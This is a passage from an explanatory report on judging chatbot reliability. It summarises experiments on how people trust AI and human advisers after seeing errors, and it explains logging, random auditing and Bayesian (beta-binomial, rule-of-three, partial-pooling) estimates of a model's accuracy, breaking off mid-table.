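| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Right 100% | Right 50% | Right 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
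| 3, conversation | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | 103 students | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | 114 students | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, GPT-5 | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages are not comparable between experiments because the final questions differed. In the first two experiments, the final question was one the participant had been very unsure about, so many might have switched anyway. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. In the fourth, participants had again been confident, but half of them were wrong.

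The comparisons within the third experiment are the most informative, because the researchers randomly assigned students both to an adviser and to feedback or no feedback. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce an adviser's influence unless students were told that the answers were wrong.

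The 67% is a worse result than it looks, because the adviser was arguing for a wrong answer on that final question. Two thirds of these students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback had accurately taught them that the adviser was usually right, which helped them judge it overall but made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

Students without feedback had some ability to spot the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was arguing for the right answer and 48% when it was not. Although they resisted about half the false arguments, at the end they were no warier of the adviser that had made them. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.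 A chatbot user may likewise dismiss one odd answer after another without trusting the chatbot any less.

Feedback did not always change behaviour as much as it changed opinion. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its final answer. The researchers expected about 40% to switch by chance, given how unsure the students had been.

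The fourth experiment suggests that people begin with a lot of trust in AI advisers and lose it when they see errors. When GPT-5 disagreed with participants in their first conversation, it persuaded 83% of them, compared with 50% for human advisers. After a perfect record over four questions, GPT-5 persuaded 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase. After a mixed record, it persuaded 55%. The human advisers gained little from a perfect record, perhaps because they often explained even the right answers badly.

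These experiments differ from ordinary use, which limits what they can show. The first three used students at one American university, who were about 21 on average. The fourth used American adults recruited online but gave all of them feedback, so the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from students. Participants earned nothing extra for being right and had just five short conversations in one sitting. Real chatbots make most of their errors without being told to argue for them, which could make the errors easier or harder to spot.

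The researchers also told participants not to look anything up, and excluded those who admitted that they had. Students without feedback were therefore like someone who never checks answers. Chatbot users can usually get feedback if they take the time.

### Keeping a log

A useful log records every request of the kind a person wants to judge, including the boring ones. The student could keep hers in a spreadsheet.

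| Request | Conditions | Chance it is right | Used it? | Result | How she found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault in a script | Error message included | 80% | Yes | Right | Site count matches her field notebook |
| Findings of a paper | Title only | 85% | No | Wrong | Opened the paper |
| Findings of a paper | Full text pasted in | 90% | Yes | Unchecked | – |
| Best test for nested plots | No data supplied | 70% | Yes | Unclear | Two textbooks disagree |

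The conditions should include the model and any settings that might matter, such as whether it could search the web. The third column is her guess about whether the answer is right, which will later let her see whether she trusts right answers more than wrong ones. She has to write it down before checking, because once she knows how an answer turned out, she will find it hard to remember what she expected.

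She should also create the entry when she makes the request. If she waits until the end of the week, she will mostly record what she remembers, and the log will have the biases she is trying to avoid. METR's second trial had a similar problem when programmers chose which tasks to submit. Most chatbots save past conversations, so anyone who finds a full log too tedious can use that history as the list of requests and write down only what it lacks.

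Before grading anything, she needs to decide what counts as wrong. A workable rule is that a summary is wrong if she would have to correct any statement in it before repeating it. Looking only for invented findings would miss the problem Illingworth now meets most often, where the source is real but the summary overstates it, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. She should count abstentions separately from right and wrong answers.

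The user should check each answer against something other than the model. Illingworth asks the chatbot for the original source of every number and every claim worth repeating, then opens it. Opening the source is necessary because a chatbot can invent one, or invent a quotation from one. Illingworth estimates that checking a figure takes about two minutes and reading around it perhaps ten.

The student's own certainty is a poor substitute for checking. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so someone equally confident in her own field would be wrong far less often. Still, the student has good reason to check the chatbot's apparent errors too. If she marks an answer wrong because it contradicts what she believes, she may be recording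 her own mistake as the chatbot's.

A script that runs without an error message is weak evidence that its output is right. The student's original script also ran, but it left out some of her field sites. Counting the sites in the output would have been a better test. Letters have no correct answer in this sense, so she could record how much she had to rewrite, but she shouldn't add those results to a count of right and wrong answers.

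### Auditing the answers that looked fine

Even a careful log will contain many answers that the user accepted without checking, and checking them all may take more time than the model saved. The user can instead check a random sample of them to estimate how many were right.

Suppose the student asks the chatbot 50 factual questions about her field over a term. She notices and confirms that 3 of the answers are wrong. If she counted the other 47 as right, she would put the chatbot's accuracy at 94%. Instead, she uses a random number generator to pick 20 of the 47, looks each one up, and finds that 3 more are wrong.

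That is 15% of the sample. Since she picked the sample at random, 15% is also her best estimate for all 47 answers that looked fine, which makes about 7 errors among them. Adding the 3 that she had already noticed gives about 10 wrong answers in 50, or an accuracy of about 80%. In general, if she notices *s* errors among *N* answers, and an audit of *n* of the others finds *w* more, the estimated number of errors is

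*s* + (*N* − *s*) × *w*/*n*.

She should use only the random sample to estimate errors among the answers that looked fine. If she divides the 6 errors she has found by all 50 answers, she gets an error rate of 12%, or 88% accuracy, but this treats the 27 answers she never checked as right. Dividing by the 23 answers she has checked gives 74% accuracy, which is too low because 3 of those answers were included only because she had already seen that they were wrong.

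Twenty answers is a small sample, so 80% is a rough estimate. But the original 94% is certainly too high, because with 6 confirmed errors, the chatbot got at most 44 of the 50 questions right, or 88%.

The audit also gives her a rough estimate of how often she spots errors. She had noticed 3 of about 10 wrong answers to this kind of question. Errors are easier to see in the answers to her coding requests, so the share there may differ, and she would need a separate audit to estimate it.

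The sample has to be random because any other choice brings back the selection that the audit is meant to remove. If she picked the answers she doubted most, she would probably find more errors than are typical of the 47. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes before acting on them, but it would make the chatbot look worse than it is. Picking the answers that are quickest to check could easily make it look better, since a model is more likely to know facts that are easy to find. For the same reason, she shouldn't replace an answer in the sample because it is tedious to check. At Illingworth's two minutes each, checking 20 simple figures would take 40 minutes, but 20 claims that each need ten minutes of reading would take over three hours. If that is too long, she can draw a smaller random sample and accept a rougher estimate.

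She won't be able to grade some answers however long she spends on them. Suppose that in the same audit she finds 3 answers wrong and 15 right, and cannot settle the other 2. Dropping those 2 would assume that they are wrong about as often as the rest, but answers that are hard to check may well be wrong more often. She can instead calculate a range. If both are right, her estimate stays at 80%. If both are wrong, the sample has 5 errors in 20, which means about 12 among the 47 and 15 in all, and the estimate falls to about 70%. Until she can settle them, "between 70% and 80%" is the fairer estimate.

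## Turning a record of successes and errors into an estimate

The small counts in the ecology student's log can mislead her. She can't conclude that a chatbot is always right because its first three answers were, or that it is useless because its first answer was wrong. She needs a rule that adjusts her estimate by a sensible amount after each result and accounts for what she had reason to think before she started counting. Statisticians have a standard rule for this that takes only addition and one division.

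### Adding results to a starting estimate

Suppose she starts asking the chatbot which statistical test suits a given set of field data. She has never checked it on this kind of task, but it has done well with her scripts, so she guesses it is right about 80% of the time. This guess is her *prior*, her estimate before counting new results. She also has to decide how much weight to give it, which she can express as a number of imagined past results. If the guess deserves about as much weight as ten checked answers, she writes it as 8 successes and 2 failures.

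Over the next month she asks 20 such questions, checks every answer with a statistician, and finds 17 right and 3 wrong. Adding these to the imagined results gives 8 + 17 = 25 successes and 2 + 3 = 5 failures. Her new estimate, the *posterior*, is 25/30, or about 83%. In general, if *a* and *b* are the successes and failures, imagined and observed together, the estimate is

*a*/(*a* + *b*).

The estimate falls between the 80% she guessed and the 85% she observed. It is closer to 85% because she has 20 real results, and her guess counts as only ten.

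Statisticians call this the beta-binomial rule, and it follows exactly from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the chatbot's unknown reliability. The prior gives each possible value of *p* a plausibility proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). This is the beta distribution, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a particular sequence of *s* right answers and *f* wrong ones is *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*. Multiplying the two expressions, as Bayes' rule requires, gives another beta distribution, with *s* added to *a* and *f* added to *b*.

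The curve also shows how uncertain the estimate is. For 25 successes and 5 failures, there is a 95% probability that the reliability lies between 68% and 94%. (In most spreadsheets, BETA.INV(0.025, 25, 5) gives the lower limit, and the same formula with 0.975 gives the upper one.) So even after a month of careful checking, she can't tell whether the chatbot gets one answer in three wrong or one in seventeen.

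The 20 results have to be all her results on this kind of task, or a random sample of them. Her earlier audit of factual answers also found 17 right and 3 wrong, but she couldn't have added those figures in the same way, because the audit covered only answers that had looked fine.

People with different priors will get different estimates from the same record. A colleague who distrusts chatbots might start from 2 imagined successes and 8 imagined failures, and would reach 19/30, or 63%, where the student reached 83%. After 200 results with the same share right, the student would be at 85% and the colleague at 82%. But if the colleague had started from 200 successes and 800 failures, the same 200 results would have raised the estimate only to 31%. A useful total for the imagined results is the number of checked answers it would take to move you halfway from your initial guess to the share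 that were right. Somebody with no idea can start from 1 success and 1 failure, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible.

### What one error should do

A confident error adds one to the count of failures, however startling it is. How much it changes the estimate depends on how much evidence there already was.

| Successes and failures so far | Estimate | After one error | After five errors in a row |
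|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 80% | 73% | 53% |
| 25 and 5 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| 80 and 20 | 80% | 79% | 76% |

Someone who has barely used a model should change her estimate of its reliability noticeably after one bad answer, while someone who has checked a hundred of its answers should hardly change hers.

An error should move the estimate further than a success does. Starting from counts of 8 right and 2 wrong, another right answer raises the estimate by 1.8 percentage points, to 82%, and a wrong one lowers it by 7.3 points. The user expects four right answers for every wrong one, so a wrong answer is more informative, and the two effects balance on average without biasing the estimate against the model. At 95% reliability, an error moves the estimate 19 times as far as a success, so part of what looks like over-reaction to a good model's mistakes is justified.

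### A record with no errors

If the log contains no errors, the observed error rate is zero, but we shouldn't expect it to stay there. We can estimate how high the true rate could still be by finding the rate that would produce an error-free log only 5% of the time. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the *rule of three*, which puts *e* at about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

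Thirty checked answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and three hundred with a rate of up to about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but thirty good answers aren't enough to show that a model is safe for work in which one error in fifty would be too many. These limits don't apply if someone picks out the best stretch of a longer record, since a model that errs regularly will still produce some long runs without an error.

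### Why ten versions of a question are not ten trials

Both rules assume that the trials are independent, meaning that once the reliability is known, one result gives no hint about the next. Suppose the student asks ten differently worded versions of one question, about the best test for plots nested within marshes. If the model has absorbed a common mistake about nested data, it will probably make it all ten times. Counting the answers as ten failures would lower her estimate from 80% to 40%, while counting them as one would lower it to 73%. The same problem arises when the model happens to know the answer. Counting ten successes would raise her estimate to 90%, while counting one would raise it to 82%.

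A formula from survey research shows how much a cluster of related results is worth. If *m* results have a correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information about the average as

*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With ten results and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts ten results to about five. Nobody with an ordinary log can measure *r*, so the simplest policy is to count each underlying question once. If seven of the ten versions were right, she can add 0.7 to the successes and 0.3 to the failures.

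Rewording a question is the most obvious source of dependence between answers, but not the only one. Answers in a single conversation may all build on an early misunderstanding, and twenty scripts that read the same badly formatted file can all fail because of it. If a model gives 300 answers without an error, but they concern only 30 underlying questions, the upper limit on its error rate is somewhere between 1% and 10%, the rule-of-three limits for 300 and 30 trials.

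### Serious errors and errors that will recur

Suppose two of the chatbot's three wrong recommendations were tests that the student's software would not run on her data. The third ran smoothly and made two marshes look different when they weren't. If she counted that one as several errors because it was more serious, she would no longer know how often the chatbot is wrong. It is better to add a severity column to the log, with grades such as "harmless", "lost time" and "would have reached the thesis", and to keep a separate count for the worst grade. Here the counts are 3 errors in 20 and 1 serious error in 20. The harm a serious error would do matters later, when she decides whether to rely on an answer.

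Separate counts also make it clear how little you can learn from a short log about the worst errors, which are usually the rarest. Even if none of the 20 answers had contained a serious error, the upper bound on the rate would still have been about 15% by the rule of three.

A single error does deserve extra weight when it reveals a cause that will operate again. Suppose the student's data logger writes dates with the day first, and the chatbot writes a script that reads 3 April as 4 March. Before this happened, she would have given a 10% chance that it always misreads the logger's dates, and a 90% chance that it handles them properly and gets 95% of such scripts right. Her estimate for the next script was therefore 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. The error was certain under the first possibility and had only a 5% chance under the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chatbot always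 misreads these dates is now

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69,

and the chance that the next script will be right is 0.31 × 0.95, or about 29%. One error has taken her from 86% to 29%.

The beta-binomial rule would never have changed her estimate so much, because its prior is spread smoothly around one central value, while hers had two separate peaks, one for a working chatbot and one for a systematic fault. She can test which explanation is right by trying another file from the logger. A correct script would rule out the fault as she described it, and a second failure would make the fault almost certain.

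The fault, if there is one, concerns scripts that read this logger's dates. She should log those scripts separately and leave her estimate for other scripts mostly unchanged. She should treat an error this way if she can name its cause and predict which requests will fail next. If she can only say that the mistake was shocking, she should count it as one error in her overall record.

In two experiments cited by *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people thought a model was less accurate after it made an error on an easy task than after it made one on a hard task. This is a fair way to judge a human adviser, since someone who can't add probably can't integrate either. But if a model's abilities don't follow human ideas of difficulty, an error on a task that looks easy may only mean that the task was harder for the model than it looked.

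### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists were studying how people react to a machine's errors well before chatbots became common. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments, five studies with 2,367 participants in all. Some participants used application data to forecast how successful business students had been. Others forecast where American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Each participant then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, which were the participant's own in four studies and someone else's in the fifth.

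In four studies, the researchers varied what participants saw before choosing: their own (or the other person's) forecasts with the correct answers, the model's forecasts with the correct answers, both, or neither. In the largest study, 1,036 people recruited online worked on the airline task. On average, the model's estimate of a state's rank was off by about 4 places, and the participants' by about 8. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the raw data, matches the published results for this study and lists the exact choices.

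| What participants saw first | Bet on the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's results | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Seeing the model's errors made people less willing to bet on it, even when they could compare those errors with their own, which were larger. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues called this pattern *algorithm aversion* and concluded that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

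The participants' stated beliefs complicate this. Those who had seen no results expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, so seeing its errors had made their beliefs more accurate. Participants who had seen both sets of results put the model's average error at 6.5 places and their own at 8.3, so on average they still thought the model was better. Yet 58% of them bet on themselves. In this report's terms, seeing the results had improved their trust but worsened their reliance. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human. When they were equally confident in both, most chose the human.

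### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured the weight that participants gave it, which is

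(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

Someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, reads advice that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 156. The guess has moved 6 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, so the person has given the advice a weight of 6/13, or 46%.

| Task | Advice from an "algorithm" | Advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 45% | 30% |
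| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 38% | 26% |

In another experiment, 88% of participants chose to stake a bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, the researchers wrongly expected people to favour the human advice.

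The two papers' results are compatible because Logg and colleagues never showed participants whether the algorithm had been right. In the 2015 studies, people who hadn't seen the model perform also either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers often cited *Algorithm Aversion* as evidence of a general distrust of machines, a claim the paper didn't make.

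People can also prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, which would justify giving up their own guess almost entirely. They gave it a weight of only 34%, compared with 24% for a single person's advice. National security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

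### How well the pattern has held up

In several later experiments, the difference between how people treat human and machine advice appeared after errors. *Understanding algorithm aversion*, in the *Journal of Forecasting*, found no general preference for human advice, but people reduced their use of advice more after a machine advised them badly than after a human did. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), participants relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, and a difference emerged only with familiar advisers that made errors. Evidence that the adviser could learn counteracted this difference.

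Algorithm aversion does not always appear, however. A separate paper also titled *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that people's aversion to AI after seeing it err disappeared as the AI's visible errors became smaller or the human's larger. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed 87 people through a series of forecasts and did not find aversion immediately after bad advice, although a study that small could easily miss it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to judge whether answers to economics questions were correct, and found that they did not rate answers lower when these were labelled as a chatbot's rather than a human economist's.

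Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a modest average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, with large differences between kinds of AI and areas of use. This average mixes people who have just seen a machine fail with people who haven't seen one perform, so we can't use it to tell how anyone responds to a particular record of successes and errors.

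*When Algorithms Err* (2023) compared errors at different points in a record. An early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while a late one reduced it less and only temporarily. Under the beta-binomial rule, an early error should have more effect because there are few other answers to weigh against it. But the rule doesn't justify the persistence, because it uses only totals. Two users who have seen the same numbers of right and wrong answers should rely on the model equally, whatever the order, unless the model has changed in the meantime. In these experiments, the difference disappeared when users had more control over how they used the predictions.

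### Five confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to isolate the effect of a machine that sounds sure when it is wrong, which none of those studies did. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they had judged correctly.

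In one experiment, a control group saw a system that was right about 70% of the time. Its confidence scores were a good guide to whether an answer was right, since right answers scored between 45% and 85% and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones with scores of 70% to 100%, and then 45 more ordinary ones. Afterwards, this group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. Five right answers with needlessly low scores did less harm.

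The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could easily have been chance. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but seven or nine lowered them no further. After the fortieth question, the group that saw five errors was still betting 5.3 cents, while the control group was betting 6.8 cents. By then the five-error group judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% in the control group, so its members were giving up money by betting less.

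Some of that caution was reasonable. On ordinary questions, answers with a score of 70% or more were always right. Under the study's settings, a participant would have seen about 14 such answers by the end, along with the five confident errors. Counting all 19, high-scoring answers were right about 74% of the time, whereas the control group could treat them as certain. Whether to count the five errors in full depends on what caused them. If the cause was a temporary fault, the 45 normal answers were good grounds for discounting the errors, but participants couldn't know that the fault wouldn't return.

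Mistrust also spread from one type of question to another. When the confident errors affected only mathematics questions or only trivia, bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other type fell by 0.53 cents. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that real users might behave differently, since the participants answered everything in one short session and real use has longer gaps. The bets also measure trust only indirectly. People bet on their own judgments of the system, so a smaller bet may reflect doubt about their ability to judge it as much as doubt about its answers.

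### Over-reaction and under-reaction together

People can both punish machines too harshly for errors and fail to learn from them, because whether a reaction is too strong depends on the record behind it. Suppose two users each think a model is 80% reliable, one after 8 successes and 2 failures and the other after 80 successes and 20 failures. Each then sees one more error and lowers her estimate to 75%. The first user has reacted too little, since her estimate should be 73%, and the second has reacted too much, since hers should be 79%. People who react to the error itself and ignore the size of the record will make both mistakes. This habit is consistent with other experiments in which people updated at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes, because people can update too slowly on average and still overreact in some cases.

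Whether people get feedback matters at least as much. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who got no feedback under-reacted even to an adviser that was always wrong. Among people who got feedback, a mixed record reduced GPT-5's influence far more than that of human advisers. This resembles algorithm aversion, although GPT-5 also had much more influence to lose.

A person can over-react to the errors she notices and still overestimate a chatbot's reliability. Suppose the 3 errors the student noticed among her 50 factual answers had annoyed her so much that she counted each one twice. She would still have put the chatbot's reliability at 88%, well above the estimate from her audit.

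## Carrying a judgement from one kind of task to another

The beta-binomial rule requires checked results on the same task, which users often don't have. The ecology student has a record on scripts and on choosing statistical tests, but she has never asked the chatbot to convert her marsh coordinates from one mapping system to another. She can start with a high estimate if success with scripts is good evidence about coordinates, but her record on scripts should hardly count if the two tasks have little in common.

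### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured such inferences in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, on subjects from law to the positions of football players. The survey did not name any model.

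For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a program to pick pairs that were more likely to change it, and collected 18,972 examples in total. They then tried to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Using only whether the first answer was right, they got an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69, and BERT, a small language model that read the questions, reached 0.81. People evidently considered more than the subject label. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change their view of a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom did not change their view of basic arithmetic.

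People generalise more from a language model's wrong answers than from its right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a person's belief would change after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. Part of this difference is justified, since someone who expects mostly right answers learns more from a wrong one. People also considered how hard the questions looked. They inferred little about a model's ability in advanced chemistry from a right answer to a basic question about colour, but a wrong answer made them doubt its chemistry too. One participant explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

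These habits work better for predicting people's answers than models' answers. In a small additional survey on chemistry and logic questions, participants saw a mixture of human and model answers without knowing which were which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. Even very similar questions could mislead them. Llama-2 70B, a model of the time, correctly answered which position Claire was playing after some football players swapped places. This raised people's expectations for an almost identical puzzle about Alice, which the model got wrong.

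### How a more capable model could do worse

Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. One answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The other also answers every question on multivariable calculus correctly, but none on single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, yet a user may conclude that it can do all mathematics and rely on it for all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, a third of the answers the user acts on will be wrong. With the first model, the user might keep to arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

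She also gets twice as many right answers from the more capable model, so she is worse off with it only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers had eight models from 2023 answer questions from 500 pairs, and compared the results with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. The score rises with belief in right answers and disbelief in wrong ones, and wrong answers count for more when a user requires more confidence before relying on a model. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569, for a user who requires 50% confidence. It had the worst, 0.379, for a user who requires 99%, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392.

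This is thin evidence that more capable models are worse when stakes are high, because the gap is about one percentage point and rests on predicted beliefs. At the 99% level, the score is a weighted average in which a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. The result is close to the average disbelief in a model's wrong answers, so giving fewer wrong answers barely improves a model's score. GPT-4's errors may have been slightly harder to foresee than Alpaca's, but this doesn't show that a cautious user would have met more of them. All eight models are now obsolete, so the lasting contribution is the method and the finding about people.

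### Tasks that are easy for people

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested more directly whether people judge a model by what humans find difficult. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its errors were unrelated to how difficult the problems were for people.

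For each 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of another person's chance of solving it by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. For this model and these problems, they were wrong to treat easy and hard problems differently in either case.

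Someone who reasons in this way tends to use a model for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux demonstrated this with two sets of problems chosen to tempt people into using AI too much. Humans got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of each. After 60 rounds of choosing between humans and the AI and seeing how their choice did, 34% of participants assigned both sets to the AI. That would give 66% right answers overall, whereas using humans for the easy set and the AI for the hard one would give 72%. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", without its name and other human touches, only 15% assigned it both sets, and the share who chose the best split rose from 55% to 73%.

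An odd error can also put people off a good system. Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, answered most questions very usefully, but in a field experiment 905 current or expectant parents saw some of its mistakes. These answers were all equally useless, but some misread the question in a more understandable way than others. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one or, more strangely, advice on brands of baby food. Among parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

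How difficult people find a question is sometimes relevant, however. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined several families of models and found that questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions where either they made no errors or people reliably caught the errors. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those examples were anecdotal and the models are now old, so current models would have to be tested to find out whether they still fail on easy questions.

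The two studies disagree about how closely a question's difficulty for people matches its difficulty for a model, and the answer probably depends on the task and the model. They agree that success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. If the student needs the chatbot for something simple, such as converting units, she should check some simple conversions rather than assume it can do them because it can debug her scripts.

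### What people carry from one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked people's beliefs about an AI assistant from one task to the next. Each of the 240 American adults in the study used what appeared to be a single assistant for three tasks in random order. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. These rates roughly followed the order of difficulty in published tests but were not meant to match any real model.

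Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 in all. In every round, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People carried some of their judgement from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief about 3 points higher on the next in the researchers' main analysis, and about 4 points higher in a simpler one.

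Within a task, participants moved their beliefs in the right direction but about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. To work out how far each person should move, Biswas and colleagues asked them beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and gives that belief the weight of ten results should fall to 64% after one error, but at half the Bayesian rate would fall only to about 67%. On a scale where 1 matches Bayes' rule, the main estimate was 0.52, and estimates using looser rules about whose hypothetical answers to include were 0.47 to 0.49. Careless hypothetical answers would also tend to push the estimate below 1, so some of the shortfall may come from the measurement rather than from stubbornness.

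People's beliefs affected whether they let the AI answer. The odds that they did so rose by about a fifth when their belief in the AI was 10 points higher. With that belief held constant, the odds fell by about 14% when their confidence in their own ability was 10 points higher. People who generally trusted automation more also began each task more optimistic about the AI, by about 8 points for each step on a five-point trust scale.

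### Is it a mistake to carry a belief over?

Biswas and colleagues treat the 3 to 4 points as a departure from rationality because their benchmark assumes that a rational person would carry nothing over between unrelated tasks. That would be right if an assistant's accuracy on one task gave no information about its accuracy on another. But participants did not know that the researchers had fixed the three accuracies in advance, and someone using an unfamiliar assistant has good reason to think that if it is good at one task, it will be good at others.

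How much she should carry over depends on the correlation between tasks. Suppose that among the assistants she might be using, reliability on grammar and on travel planning have a correlation of *r* and vary by similar amounts. Her best starting estimate for travel planning, assuming a straight-line relationship, is then

usual travel reliability + *r* × (this assistant's grammar reliability − usual grammar reliability).

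If *r* is 0.3, an assistant that is 10 points better at grammar should be 3 points better at travel planning, so the observed carry-over of 3 or 4 points is about right. But Zhu found that models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which suggests that the correlations between real models on standard tests are well above 0.3. If so, the observed carry-over could be too small.

The formula also implies that a user should carry over how an assistant compares with others on the same task, not its raw score. If most assistants are right 30% of the time on a difficult task, an assistant that also scores 30% has given the user no reason to expect less of it elsewhere. A user who already knows how an assistant compares with others learns less from its results on one more task.

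It is also somewhat unclear how much people in the experiment carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Some people give higher ratings than others on every task, and this alone would make their beliefs about successive tasks correlate. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant's beliefs only with that person's beliefs on other tasks, a belief 10 points higher on one task went with a starting belief only 0.4 points higher on the next, which could easily be chance. This comparison probably underestimates the carry-over. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to end it high as well, so even an ordinary belief at the start of the third task will look like a drop.

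The tasks came in random order, which allows a cleaner comparison. Participants began a task about 5 points more optimistic if the AI had been right 90% of the time on the previous task than if it had been right 30% of the time, after controlling for which task came next. Slow updating partly explains why a 60-point difference in accuracy changed their expectations by only about 5 points. But on these figures, experience with one task had a real, though fairly small, effect on what people expected from the next.

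### Partial pooling

The student can do better than carry over a fixed share of her belief, because she knows how many results she has on each kind of task. *Partial pooling* is a way of combining a kind's own record with the model's record elsewhere, giving more weight to whichever has more evidence behind it. The estimate for a kind of task is

(successes + *m* × overall mean)/(trials + *m*),

where the overall mean is the model's average reliability across kinds of task, and *m* is the number of results that this mean is worth. It is the beta-binomial rule with a prior taken from other tasks.

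Suppose the overall mean is 85% and *m* is 10.

| Results on this kind of task | Share right | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
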